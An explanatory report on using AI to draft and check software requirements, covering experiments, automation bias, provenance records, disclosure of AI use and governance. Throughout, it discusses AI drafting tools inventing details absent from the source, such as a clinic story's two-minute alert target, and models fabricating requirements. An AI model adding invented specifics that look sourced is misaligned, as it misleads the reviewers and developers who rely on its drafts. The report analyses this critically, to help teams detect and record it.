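The story passes every test that a reader can apply to its wording, even though the AI invented the two-minute target. The invented figure helps it pass, because "soon enough to offer the slot to someone else" would have been closer to the truth but harder to verify. A reviewer or tool that requires measurable targets may therefore encourage the AI to make them up.

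Clear writing is also a poor sign that a specification is faithful to its source. In another part of their study, Dąbrowski and colleagues had five small models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini) turn 90 app reviews into specifications. The two best-rated combinations of model and prompt scored 5 out of 5 for clarity but only 3 for fidelity, which dropped when a model fabricated requirements. Phi-3 Mini scored mostly 4s for fidelity but 2s and 3s for clarity. One person gave all the scores, and the models are long outdated. Current models probably fabricate less, but they also write more fluently, so their wording is no better a guide to which details they made up.

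### Students who inspected with ChatGPT

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Giovanna Broccia and six colleagues tested whether AI helps people find faults in requirements. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florence inspected two documents a week apart, one with ChatGPT and one without. Half had ChatGPT in the first session and half in the second. This crossover design let the researchers compare each student's work with and without ChatGPT.

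The first document held 40 requirements for the video game Arkanoid, 21 of them with a fault. The second held 39 for the game Snake, 19 of them with a fault. The faults were "smells", signs in the wording or logic that a requirement may cause trouble. There were nine types:

- subjective language, such as "user-friendly"
- optional parts, such as "if needed"
- weak verbs, such as "may"
- vague pronouns
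- passive voice that hides who does what
- negative phrases
- contradictions between requirements
- conflicting numbers
- other ambiguities

The students had a lesson beforehand and a sheet of definitions and examples. They marked each smell in a spreadsheet and judged whether it was harmful, with no time limit.

The researchers scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of the student's marks that were right) and recall (the share of the real smells that the student found).

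F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a document contains 20 smells and a student marks ten, eight of them correctly, the student's precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. Marking everything would raise recall but sharply lower precision, so it isn't a good way to raise F1. The researchers calculated F1 for each type of smell and averaged the results, which gave rare types the same weight as common ones.

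Students scored about 8% lower at detecting smells when they used ChatGPT, but the 95% intervals around the two averages overlap, so the true loss could be smaller, or there may be none. They took about as long either way, and ChatGPT made no real difference to how well they judged whether a smell was harmful. Broccia and colleagues suspect that students left some of the reading to the AI, which is plausible, but the study did not record how they read.

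The study also found that students who began with ChatGPT learned less. Their scores rose by about 7% between sessions (6% in the paper's own summary), compared with about 12% for those who began without it. This result is less secure than it looks, because both groups switched conditions between the sessions. If *t* is the effect of ChatGPT on a score, these are the gains that each group would show:

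| Group | Gain from first to second session |
|---|---|
| Began without ChatGPT | What they learned + *t* |
| Began with ChatGPT | What they learned − *t* |

The two gains aren't enough to determine three unknowns. The 7% and 12% are estimates from a statistical model that holds the use of ChatGPT constant. To separate learning from *t*, the model has to rely on comparisons between two different groups of 17 people, which a crossover design is meant to avoid. Everyone also inspected Arkanoid first and Snake second, so part of both gains may come from Snake being the easier document.

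Experienced analysts might have used ChatGPT more critically than these students, who worked with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now outdated. The AI also helped the students inspect a document it hadn't drafted, whereas at the clinic it writes the draft. All nine smells were visible in the document itself. The only smell in the clinic's revised story is the weak verb "can", so a student with a perfect score could still have approved the two minutes.

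### AI as the checker

If AI doesn't help people inspect requirements better, a team might have it do the inspection instead. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, taken from a NASA design competition. Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, first agreed on which requirements broke which INCOSE criteria, and found about 30 faults. Each model then judged the same requirements 100 times, with the project description and the criteria in its prompt.

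Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest model at the time, found a median of 33% of the faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items, or about 20 missed faults and ten false alarms in a typical run. The share of faults it found ranged from 13% to 50% across runs with the same prompt, so someone who runs such a check once can't tell whether it was a good run. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, but the results were about as unstable at zero as at higher values.

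The model did worst on necessity and correctness, the criteria that could expose an invented requirement. It never found a fault of necessity, though the reported error rates imply that the experts had found only one. It missed about 89% of the correctness faults, which the error rates imply was usually eight out of nine. INCOSE defines a correct requirement as "an accurate representation of the need, source, or higher-level requirement" behind it. The model missed most of these faults even though its prompt included the project description to compare with.

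GPT-5, released in August 2025, found 47% of the faults, but GPT-5.5, released eight months later, found only 30%. The paper's abstract attributes the 47% to an Anthropic model, but the results section attributes it to GPT-5. All the models did better on 20 cruder requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the faults in these and wrongly flagged only 3% of the sound items. This suggests that AI checkers are best at finding the faults that a careful person would also notice.

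Newer models have since overtaken all ten. In *MARQ*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 3 12B, a small model that a firm can run on its own computers. They ran each model with the basic prompt and again with a checklist of rules explaining how experts apply each criterion.

| Model | Faults found | Sound items wrongly flagged | F1 |
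|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 26% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the checklist | 83% | 11% | 0.80 |

Opus 5 found nearly twice as many faults as Opus 4.7, but it also raised more false alarms. Based on its results with the basic prompt, it would miss about 11 faults and raise about 19 false alarms per run, so the older finding that misses outnumber false alarms no longer holds for it. The checklist improved both measures, with the largest gains in correctness and conformance. GPT-5.6 Sol improved less, from an F1 of 0.52 to 0.62, and it raised more false alarms as it found more faults. Gemma's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.53.

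The checklist and the answer key came from the same experts. The checklist's rules don't mention the 13 requirements, but one of the researchers compiled the rules from the reasoning the experts used while judging. The 83% therefore partly measures how well the model can imitate this panel, and another firm's experts might judge differently. Such imitation is still useful to a firm that wants its own standards applied consistently. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) similarly found that models could reliably assess the meaning of user stories when given clear criteria. Project documents can also help. Shefa and colleagues cite one study in which material about the James Webb Space Telescope improved the detection of ambiguity and reduced false alarms, and another in which domain documents helped with ambiguity but had mixed effects on finding conflicts.

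These scores don't show how AI compares with an ordinary reviewer, because the experts set the correct answers and no other reviewers were tested. Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, came closer to that comparison by asking 21 systems engineers to judge 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical instruments. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the engineers' individual judgements 85% of the time, GPT-4 45% and Llama 3 about 48%.

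The 85% figure can't be right as described, because the engineers disagreed so much that a model matching the majority on every requirement would have matched only about 69% of their individual answers. The figure looks like agreement with the majority on 17 of the 20 requirements. A program that rejected every requirement would have scored higher, at 90%, because the majority found fault with 18 of the 20. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

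The engineers' disagreement is the more lasting result. On six of the 20 requirements, no more than 60% of them agreed, so a fault that one competent reviewer "misses" may not be a fault to another. Levy and colleagues left correctness out of the test, reasoning that it needs checking against the underlying analysis, so their study doesn't cover invented details.

### Where AI support produced better documents

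Other experiments are more favourable to AI. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared four ways of producing a requirements document for a room-booking system. One group of three professionals discussed the problem and wrote the document themselves. Another group of three discussed it on a platform called Strateegia, whose writing tool, based on GPT-4.1, then produced the document. A language model wrote the third document from the problem description alone and the fourth from a transcript of the first group's discussion. Two requirements specialists rated the four documents.

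| How the document came about | Completeness | Clarity | Traceability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| People discuss on the platform, AI writes | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| AI only | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI writes from the first group's transcript | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Comparing the first and last rows is most informative because both documents came from the same discussion. The AI wrote it up better than the participants did. With one document per method, six participants and two raters, the result could easily be a fluke of one group or one text. It fits with *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026), which found that AI-written user stories matched or slightly exceeded experts' stories in readability, though they often repeated each other. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* was less positive, finding that AI stories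 were generally comparable to human ones but met the criteria for acceptance less often.

These results are compatible with those of the Florence experiment, where people looked for faults with AI's help. Here AI organised what people had already worked out, a task that suits it. The specialists rated completeness, clarity, consistency, ambiguity, detail and traceability, but not whether each requirement had a basis in the discussion, so a sensible invention could have raised a document's score for completeness. Better evidence on faithfulness comes from the 26 people who compared AI rewrites with their own requirements and, on average, found the rewrites closer to what they had meant. Because they were judging their own intentions, they could notice distortions that an outside rater would miss.

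### Automation bias

A reviewer with the source at hand may still accept an invented detail because the AI proposed it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the clinic's product owner approves the two minutes. People can also overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. For example, the clinic's draft doesn't mention the lunch hour, so nobody asks what happens when reception is unstaffed.

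Most research on automation bias comes from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, because those who trust a machine with one task attend to something else. According to a 2017 review cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a heavy mental load makes the bias worse, which is a concern for a product owner with forty new stories to read. Language models add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so rates from cockpits and hospitals can't be applied to requirements backlogs.

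In a study by Lubos and colleagues, reviewers moved closer to an AI's verdicts on software requirements after seeing them with explanations. People with a background in software first judged ten requirements for a stopwatch app and 63 for a smart home against the nine ISO characteristics. They then saw Llama 2's verdicts and explanations and said whether they agreed. Agreement between the reviewers and the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.40 to 0.75 for the stopwatch and from 0.05 to 0.22 for the smart home.

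Lubos and colleagues think Llama 2 helped people correct their own mistakes, but some of the change may be deference to the model. Before they saw its verdicts, the reviewers had found faults that it missed, and they dropped all of them afterwards. Llama 2 wasn't reliable enough to justify this much trust. It classified all ten stopwatch requirements as covering more than one thing, including one that covered only starting the stopwatch by tapping a "Start" button. But the study had no answer key apart from the reviewers' own votes, so it can't show how many of their changes were improvements.

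Deference can cancel the benefit of a second checker. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of faults and an AI catches 63%, as Opus 5 did with the basic prompt. If their misses are unrelated, only about 15% of faults (0.40 × 0.37) get past both. If the reviewer stops looking for faults the AI hasn't flagged, 37% get through, barely fewer than the 40% the reviewer would miss alone. In the override-rate formula, *d* would be 0.85 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

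The most promising remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduced it in research on AI-assisted decisions cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations are less dependable, because they increased over-reliance in some research and reduced it where checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. For requirements, this favours a tool that shows the relevant line of the meeting note beside each detail over one that writes a persuasive rationale or, like TenderZen, gives no references. *Confirmation bias* lists other proposals, such as showing arguments for an alternative or an estimate of the AI's uncertainty.

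Experts on requirements disagree about whether AI or people should check first. Levy and colleagues recommend that AI go first, fixing compound or vague requirements and tagging other problems, so that engineers can concentrate on whether a requirement is necessary and feasible. Broccia and colleagues suggest using AI only after the first inspection, especially with novices. Neither study compared the two orders. The wider research on over-reliance supports letting people go first, at least for faults that AI often misses. AI can reasonably go first on spelling, templates and vague words, where a missed fault does little harm. People who go first can still rely too much on AI, since the reviewers in the study by Lubos and colleagues had judged everything alone before they changed their minds. To guard against this, reviewers would need to keep their first list of faults and give a reason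 for each one they dropped.

A reviewer can read the source before seeing the AI's draft. Before opening the story, the clinic's product owner could take a minute to write down that the meeting note establishes that staff miss cancellations, but leaves open who needs to know, how, and how soon.

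## What records teams keep of AI's part in a requirement

The product owner's list of what the meeting note leaves open is useful during the review, but it can help someone later only if it is kept with the story. In *AI for Requirements Engineering*, 12 of the 32 adopters reported keeping records, and 12, not necessarily the same people, reported telling users about AI's part. A team can do one without the other, and it can have good traceability without doing either.

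| Record | At the clinic | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Links from the story to the meeting note, the code and the tests | If reception's needs change, what else has to change? |
| Provenance record | A note that the AI proposed two minutes and the product owner kept the figure | Where did this detail come from? |
| Disclosure | A label on the story, "Drafted with AI" | Should I read this more closely? |

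The three are easy to confuse because they may all sit in the same Jira ticket. A link to the meeting note would look the same whether the AI or the product owner had made up the two-minute figure. Developers can see from the label that AI took part, but not which details to question.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,786 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that open-source maintainers had flagged as careless AI work. Two thirds linked to a related entry in the project's issue tracker, but only 13.9% disclosed the use of AI at the start. Another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Contributors in general may disclose AI use more often, since the study covered only flagged work.

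### A record for the clinic's story

For the clinic's revised story, which still contains the two-minute limit, a minimal provenance record would have six fields.

| Field | Entry for the clinic's story | What someone can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage and prompt | Staff meeting, 9 November: "Clinic staff keep missing cancelled appointments." Prompt: "Turn this note into a user story." | Whether anyone asked for an alert or a time limit |
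| Tool and model version | The Jira assistant, with the model's name and release number | Which other stories to recheck if this model tends to invent time limits |
| AI's draft | Text message to the receptionist within two minutes, with the patient's name and the appointment time | Whether the two minutes were already in the AI's text |
| Reviewer | The product owner, who compared the draft with the meeting note | Whom to ask, and which faults they could have noticed |
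| Changes and reasons | Alert instead of text message, because reception may prefer the booking screen. Name removed for privacy. Two minutes kept without asking reception. | Whether anyone chose the two minutes or merely left them in |
| Approval date | 12 November | Whether developers started before approval, and whether the source has changed since |

We need two of these fields to establish who introduced the two-minute limit. The draft shows that the limit was in the AI's text, but the AI could have copied it from the note or the prompt. If the product owner had typed "they need to know within a couple of minutes", the AI would only have reworded a person's guess. Neither the note nor the prompt contains such a limit, so the AI introduced it.

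The note that nobody checked the two-minute limit is the easiest part of the record to forget. Software can compare the draft with the approved story and list every change, but it would not list the limit, which is the same in both versions. A developer who wants to relax the limit needs that note more than the list of changes.

A record of the reviewer's name is useful only if it also shows what the reviewer saw. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) discuss the "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly answer for what an AI system does. They argue that avoiding it requires at least one person to have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Their subject is software that contains generative AI, but the condition fits AI-drafted requirements too. An approver who had never seen the meeting note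 would have control over the clinic's story without the understanding. Mao and colleagues observe that information about oversight tends to be scattered across informal documents and discussions. At the clinic, the note might be on a wiki page and the prompt in a chat window, while only the product owner knows the reasons.

### What a team cannot find out without records

If the two-minute alert turns out to be expensive, a team that has only the finished story cannot tell where the limit came from. The AI may have invented it, the product owner may have put it in the prompt, or a developer may have added it during refinement for a good technical reason. Changing the prompts might help in the first case but not in the other two.

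The team also cannot calculate how often people override the AI, because that requires the drafts as well as the finished stories. *IDEA2* (Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps both the drafts and the final versions. The tool drafts requirements for ontologies (structured models of the concepts in a field) as questions that the ontology must be able to answer. In a trial with four experts from Unilever, the AI drafted 103 questions about laboratory data. The experts accepted 98 in the first round, three more after the AI rewrote them, and one after a second rewrite.

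The rejection rate in these results depends on what is counted. The experts rejected five of the 103 first drafts (4.9%) and reached a negative verdict in eight of 110 reviews (7.3%), but only one of the 103 questions (1%) never passed. A team that had kept only the 102 accepted questions could not calculate any of these rates.

A log can also raise doubts about the review itself. The Unilever experts voted to accept about 93% of the time. Any two experts disagreed about 10% of the time, close to the 12% expected if they had accepted the same share at random, so they seldom rejected the same questions. They also worked fast, spending about 14 seconds on each question in the first round according to one figure in the paper and 35 according to another. Good drafts could explain all of this, since they leave reviewers little to reject, but careless reviewing would produce much the same log.

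An auditor checking whether a review took place has even less evidence. An "approved" status in Jira shows only that someone set it. The email approvals that Gray Matter Technologies required would at least show the sender and date, but not what the approver had compared the text with. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a "chronological, tamper-evident record" that links technical decisions to the people who approved them. The paper covers building and running AI models, but tampering matters for requirements too. If the clinic's product owner can fill in the reviewer field the night before an audit, the entry is poor evidence of a review.

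A team without records has trouble learning which tasks AI does badly. Li and Ren asked practitioners how they use AI output in early requirements work. About 13% said they used it unmodified, 30% changed it slightly, 24% revised it heavily and 31% treated it only as reference material. Each answer covers all of a person's AI use in that work, so the survey can't show which tasks AI does badly. A log of individual user stories might show that the AI splits large stories well but keeps inventing time limits.

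The 31% are a problem for any log because a product owner who reads the AI's draft and then writes the story from scratch may not think of the story as AI-generated. If they include the two minutes they remember from the draft, the AI has still shaped the requirement, even though they wrote all of it themselves.

### Sources a reviewer can open

Reviewers need the source passage before the other five fields, because they can use it before they approve anything. TenderZen's analyses at XITASO lacked references to the source passages, and Steghöfer notes that a complex tender can have up to 30 documents of 20 to 30 pages each.

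Suppose an AI analysis includes a requirement that the supplier store all data in Germany. A product owner can confirm the requirement by finding it in the tender, but if the AI made it up, they would have to look through as many as 900 pages to be sure. The tender team spends one and a half to two hours a day on three to five tenders, or roughly half an hour on each, which is too little time for such a search. Steghöfer reports that verification was difficult, but does not report that any particular error got through.

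Missing references make it harder for practitioners to do their most common check, which is comparing AI output with the original transcripts, notes or documents. Two thirds of Li and Ren's respondents said they did this, while 59% said they consulted another AI tool, 56% consulted domain documents and standards, and 27% asked stakeholders or team members.

Developers want these links. In the second survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 94% of those with a firm view wanted traceable artefacts, and 99% wanted verifiable evidence for the AI's claims. A participant at Pfizer described a system in which "every curated claim links to one or more raw source documents". A participant at Microsoft was frustrated at "constantly having to remind" the AI to work from the actual sources, so developers can't assume they will get such links.

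Some research prototypes create the links as they generate the text. *ReqGenX* (2026) divides an existing specification into sections and then into single statements. It gives each artefact it generates an identifier and stores this with the source statement, section and document. Its developers use the links to check the AI's output against the specification and do not claim complete traceability for industry.

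### Telling other people that AI took part

Disclosure has less support than source links. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 95% of developers with a firm view said that a guideline on labelling AI's contributions applied to their work, but only 81% wanted to adopt it. One supporter called it "critical" for effective review to know that code came from AI. An opponent feared that labels would give people an excuse ("not my fault, AI wrote that!"). Another, who labelled their own contributions instead, thought AI labels were pointless when people assume that AI generates 90% of the work. Developers with more AI experience were less willing to adopt labels (78%) than those with less experience (86%).

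The worry about excuses is reasonable if the label mentions only the AI. Some participants described marking content as both AI-generated and human-reviewed, which leaves a person responsible for it. The developer who labels only their own contributions may be right that a label on nearly everything doesn't help reviewers decide where to look. For the clinic's developers, a comment beside the two-minute figure would be more useful than a label on the whole story.

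Open-source projects often justify disclosure of AI use as a help to reviewers. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the rule of Spec Kit, a toolkit for developing software from written specifications. According to the rule, undisclosed AI use makes it harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 137 AI policies, just under half of those it examined, require disclosure. The Python project says only that it appreciates disclosure, while the project behind FreeCAD, a design program, asks for it in two places.

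Contributors often leave no visible disclosure of AI use, even when a project asks for one. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched for disclosures in 19 scientific software projects. Eight were mainstream Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure in their pull request templates, but the median project had one on 4.56% of its 2026 pull requests. Among the 11 quantum computing projects, three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43%. These are minimum figures for AI use, and one person can heavily influence them. In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

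Some teams tell their AI tools not to credit the AI. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for coding agents. Among files with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI and 3.5% required it. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. All of these figures concern contributions to software projects, mostly code. Firms may handle requirements differently, though a product owner has no stronger reason than a programmer to add a label that nobody enforces.

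The survey item about telling "users" could refer to colleagues who work with the requirements or to people who will use the software. The difference matters because a developer who learns that AI drafted the clinic's story can read it more sceptically, while a receptionist can do more with a specific question, such as whether two minutes is right, than with being told that AI helped.

### Intent debt and cognitive debt

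Records also help people who want to change the software rather than find an error. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey uses "intent debt" for missing or incomplete records of the goals, reasons and constraints that people and AI agents need in order to change a system safely. Storey distinguishes this from cognitive debt, which is the loss of a team's shared understanding. In one example, a student team's progress stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

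Intent debt can lead to cognitive debt. While the clinic's product owner is around, developers can ask why the story specifies an alert. If the product owner leaves and nobody has written the reasons down, the team cannot recover that understanding from the documents. Besides cognitive debt within teams, Steghöfer sees intent debt at XITASO building up between the product owner and the AI when a draft enters the backlog without close review.

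A provenance record can reduce intent debt, although for the two-minute limit the product owner can record only that nobody chose the figure. That is still useful, because a developer who knows it can propose ten minutes without fear of breaking something important. Without a record, a cautious team may spend weeks meeting a limit that no one wanted.

Storey argues that teams should record their intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. If someone asks an AI six months later why the clinic chose two minutes, it could easily give a sensible reason that nobody ever had. Storey warns more generally that AI-written documentation can look like understanding when the team has none. One established format for recording intent is the architectural decision record, a short note of what a team decided, why, and what it rejected.

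Records do less to reduce cognitive debt, because they help only once people read and discuss them. For that, Storey suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. The clinic's team could do the same with a user story, and a developer who could not explain the two minutes would have found the problem. The argument for both debts relies on examples and related research rather than measurements, so teams have good reasons to keep records but no estimate of the benefit.

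### Whether the effort pays

Filling in six fields by hand for every story would be tedious, and nobody would consult most of the records. Some of Li and Ren's respondents already found that checking and correcting AI output could take as long as doing the task themselves, so for them any further paperwork would make using AI slower than working by hand.

The trade-off depends on how often someone needs a record. Suppose that a record takes c minutes to make, that a share q of stories later raises a question it would answer, and that each answer saves h minutes. Keeping records saves time overall if

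qh > c

If each record took three minutes and each answer saved two hours, at least one story in 40 would have to raise such a question to make up the time spent on records. If a record took ten seconds, one in 720 would be enough. These numbers are invented, and a team would have to estimate its own, but they show that the objection is much stronger against long forms than against short notes.

Keeping these records has drawbacks besides the time it takes. A saved prompt may contain patients' names, so the clinic would have to protect its log as carefully as its other patient data. When a field is compulsory, people are also tempted to type "checked" and move on, and an auditor could mistake that entry for evidence of a review.

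The quickest option is to record only the details that the AI added and the reviewer kept. The clinic's record could read "Two minutes: from the AI, not confirmed." Labeling the whole story is about as quick. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project, picoclaw, that requires contributors to choose one of three labels: fully AI-generated and checked by a person, mostly AI-generated with significant human changes, or mostly human-written. The clinic's story would get the second label. A developer who saw it would know roughly how the story was written but would have no reason to question the time limit in particular.

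Software can collect most of the remaining information. The tool built by Watkiss-Leek and colleagues stores whether a person or the AI wrote each question, a link to the source document, the model and its settings, every version, and the reviewers' votes and comments. It runs on Notion, an ordinary workspace application, and builds the record as the experts do their reviews. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes small programs that log events as they happen, in storage that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Saving whole conversations with the AI is much less common. *To Ban or not to Ban?* found only a few projects that asked contributors to document their prompts or exchanges.

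Reviewers may be more willing to give reasons if they benefit from them immediately. In a second trial, Watkiss-Leek and colleagues had the AI rewrite, with little or no feedback, 23 questions about museum collections that earlier reviewers had rejected. Three experts accepted 16 of the rewrites and commented on the other seven. The AI then revised those seven, and the experts accepted six. The trial had no comparison group, so a second attempt without comments might have fixed some of them too. Still, it suggests that a reason written for the record can also improve the next draft.

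The clinic's assistant could automatically save the note, the prompt, the model version, both versions of the story and the approval date. It could not log whether the product owner had phoned reception about the two minutes, so somebody still has to write that down.

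## Why governance tends to be reactive

*AI for Requirements Engineering* reports that most adopters review, correct and check what the AI writes, but only a minority assess risk, keep records, tell users about AI's part or protect their AI tools and data. A record can take only a few seconds to write, yet 20 of the 32 adopters did not report keeping any. The three researchers call this pattern "reactive rather than proactive governance". At a clinic, for example, reactive governance would mean that the product owner deletes a patient's name when it turns up in a user story, while systematic governance would mean deciding beforehand whether the AI assistant may handle patient data at all.

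In their discussion, the researchers interpret the counts as showing that practitioners put "immediate productivity over long-term accountability and organizational learning". The counts show what adopters do, but not why they leave the rest undone. A team that skips risk assessment to save time would look the same in these results as one that never thought of it, or one whose legal department does it.

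The label "reactive" also fits the counts imperfectly. Teams normally arrange training and privacy rules before they rely on a tool, and 19 of the 32 adopters reported each of these. The results don't show that most adopters avoid systematic practices altogether. Twelve adopters reported risk assessment, 12 reported record-keeping and 11 reported security. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 12 and all 32 adopters reported at least one of the three. It is safer to conclude only that at least 14 of the 26 adopters who reported review did not report assessing risk.

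### Review needs only a reader

A product owner can review a story alone, without a budget or anyone's permission. To assess risk, someone has to list the tasks the team uses AI for, judge how much harm a fault in each could do, and have the authority to tell colleagues to stop. The clinic's product owner can remove a patient's name from one story, but may not be able to ban everyone on the project from pasting patient data into the assistant.

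Evidence that such work lacks an owner comes mainly from firms that build AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how practitioners deal with fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work a lower priority than developing AI. The teams responsible for it are understaffed, and it is often unclear who should maintain the documentation. In finance, human resources and healthcare, some organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

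Lai and colleagues heard similar accounts about the EU's AI Act in requirements work. One survey respondent's main challenge was finding the capacity to meet the Act's obligations while under daily pressure to deliver. Industry interviewees said their firms often handled this work on a best-effort basis. Several organisations had policies only in draft, and just one of the 15 respondents reported internal requirements that were fully in place and monitored.

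These accounts support a milder version of the productivity interpretation. People with a deadline do the oversight that fits into the day's work. They may care about accountability but lack both the time and the authority to organise it.

### Tools arrive before rules

XITASO applied some rules early, building its 2023 chatbot to comply with EU data protection law. Between April and July 2024, the firm asked its staff communities where else AI could help, and 11 communities proposed 20 uses. A committee of four experts then chose two areas to pursue, backlog management and tender management. According to Steghöfer, the committee judged uses by how closely they related to requirements work, how much time they could save and how complex the task was, but not by risk. Among the studies of requirements work, this is the most direct sign of a firm putting productivity first, though it comes from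 one firm and the committee may have considered risk separately.

Individuals introduced some of the later practices. When one product owner began working out requirements with Claude Code, developers no longer helped shape them, although nobody had decided on that change. Steghöfer observes that teams usually adapt to AI "silently and individually rather than through deliberate redesign". XITASO has no strict reporting hierarchy and leaves most decisions to its teams, so it may not be obvious who would assess such a change for the whole firm.

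Writing rules doesn't guarantee that people follow them, as the popularity of unapproved ChatGPT at Gray Matter Technologies suggests.

Customers also set rules. Some of XITASO's customers forbid AI or severely limit the choice of tools, and one product owner said customers refused to connect Product Copilot because of "legal issues". Another, whose customer had approved Microsoft Copilot, lacked the licence that would let it read project documents. These restrictions are proactive, because the customer decides before anyone uses the tool, but they cover access to AI and not what happens to its output. A product owner who has permission to use Copilot still doesn't know which drafts need a second reader. A firm with many customers may also struggle to write one set of rules, since each customer permits something different.

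### Encouragement without instructions

In the Microsoft survey by Ulloa and colleagues, 68% of managers said they encouraged their staff to use generative AI, and 28% of managers said unclear company policy made using it difficult for their teams. A manager can urge people to use AI without being able to tell them what they may use it for. One product manager complained of having "no choice but to use GenAI at work without discussing ethical concerns".

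Unclear policy was far from the most common difficulty. About 55% of managers chose a lack of time to experiment or adopt new processes, and 54% chose concern about accuracy or bias. Among product managers without staff, 14% said unclear privacy or security guidelines limited their use. So unclear policy was a minority complaint at Microsoft, where staff had had licences for more than three years. Firms with less experience may have vaguer rules, but this survey cannot show that.

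People who know about a problem don't always act on it. Among product managers without staff, 67% knew of ethical issues with the tools and 49% regularly acted on them, so at least 27% of those who knew did not regularly act. One product manager said they knew about the biases but "wouldn't know what to do" to correct them. Training might solve that problem, which is a lack of skill rather than a preference for speed over accountability.

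Many people who build AI also lack the skills they need. In more than 120 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, even practitioners whose job included responsible AI often lacked expertise or training. Many participants in one study applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A product owner could misuse a requirements checklist in the same way, by ticking "verifiable" for the two-minute limit and treating the story as checked.

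### Processes that people ignore

Even if teams govern reactively because they lack formal processes, adding some may not help. Deng and colleagues found that many firms that build AI had policies, templates and dedicated staff, but practitioners in several studies feared that the work was turning into box-ticking.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe reactive governance inside a technology organisation, which they observed for about 22 hours in 2023. The governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching, but responsible AI (the "RAI" of the title) came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings to which the governance team was invited. A data scientist filling in a template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the one on data sources, which she needed for her own task. One team filled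 in its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Another data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately answered that the project had none.

These people had guidance and help, so a lack of rules or skills does not fully explain their behaviour. They thought the process was irrelevant to their work. A member of the team that filled in its templates afterwards could truthfully have reported in a survey that the team kept records. Higher figures for record-keeping and risk assessment would therefore not prove that governance had become systematic.

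Teams that draft requirements with AI may have more reason to take part in governance, because a bad user story often causes them rework, while a biased model mostly harms people its developers never meet. But the clinic's developers could just as easily say that a cancellation alert raises no concerns, and they don't know the patient whose name appears on a receptionist's phone either.

### Other ways to read the survey

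Many respondents to *AI for Requirements Engineering* were developers or project leads, who may not know what their organisation does about AI. A legal department can assess an assistant before the firm buys it, and a security team can restrict its access, without telling the developers. One Microsoft product manager was not "super worried" about AI risks because the company had "solid privacy & security controls". If some adopters left this work to specialists and didn't report it, the figures for security and risk assessment are too low. This is a weaker explanation for the record-keeping figure, because records are of little use to people writing requirements if they don't know the records exist.

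Light governance may also be a sensible choice. A team that uses AI only to reword its own stories, and reads every one, might gain little from a formal risk assessment. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 53% of respondents would accept AI decisions without human approval, but only in low-risk uses, and someone still has to decide which uses those are. The clinic's alert seems like a small convenience, but it discloses a patient's name. A team that thinks about this for five minutes and settles on a quick read-through has assessed the risk, but the survey cannot distinguish it from a team that never considered the question.

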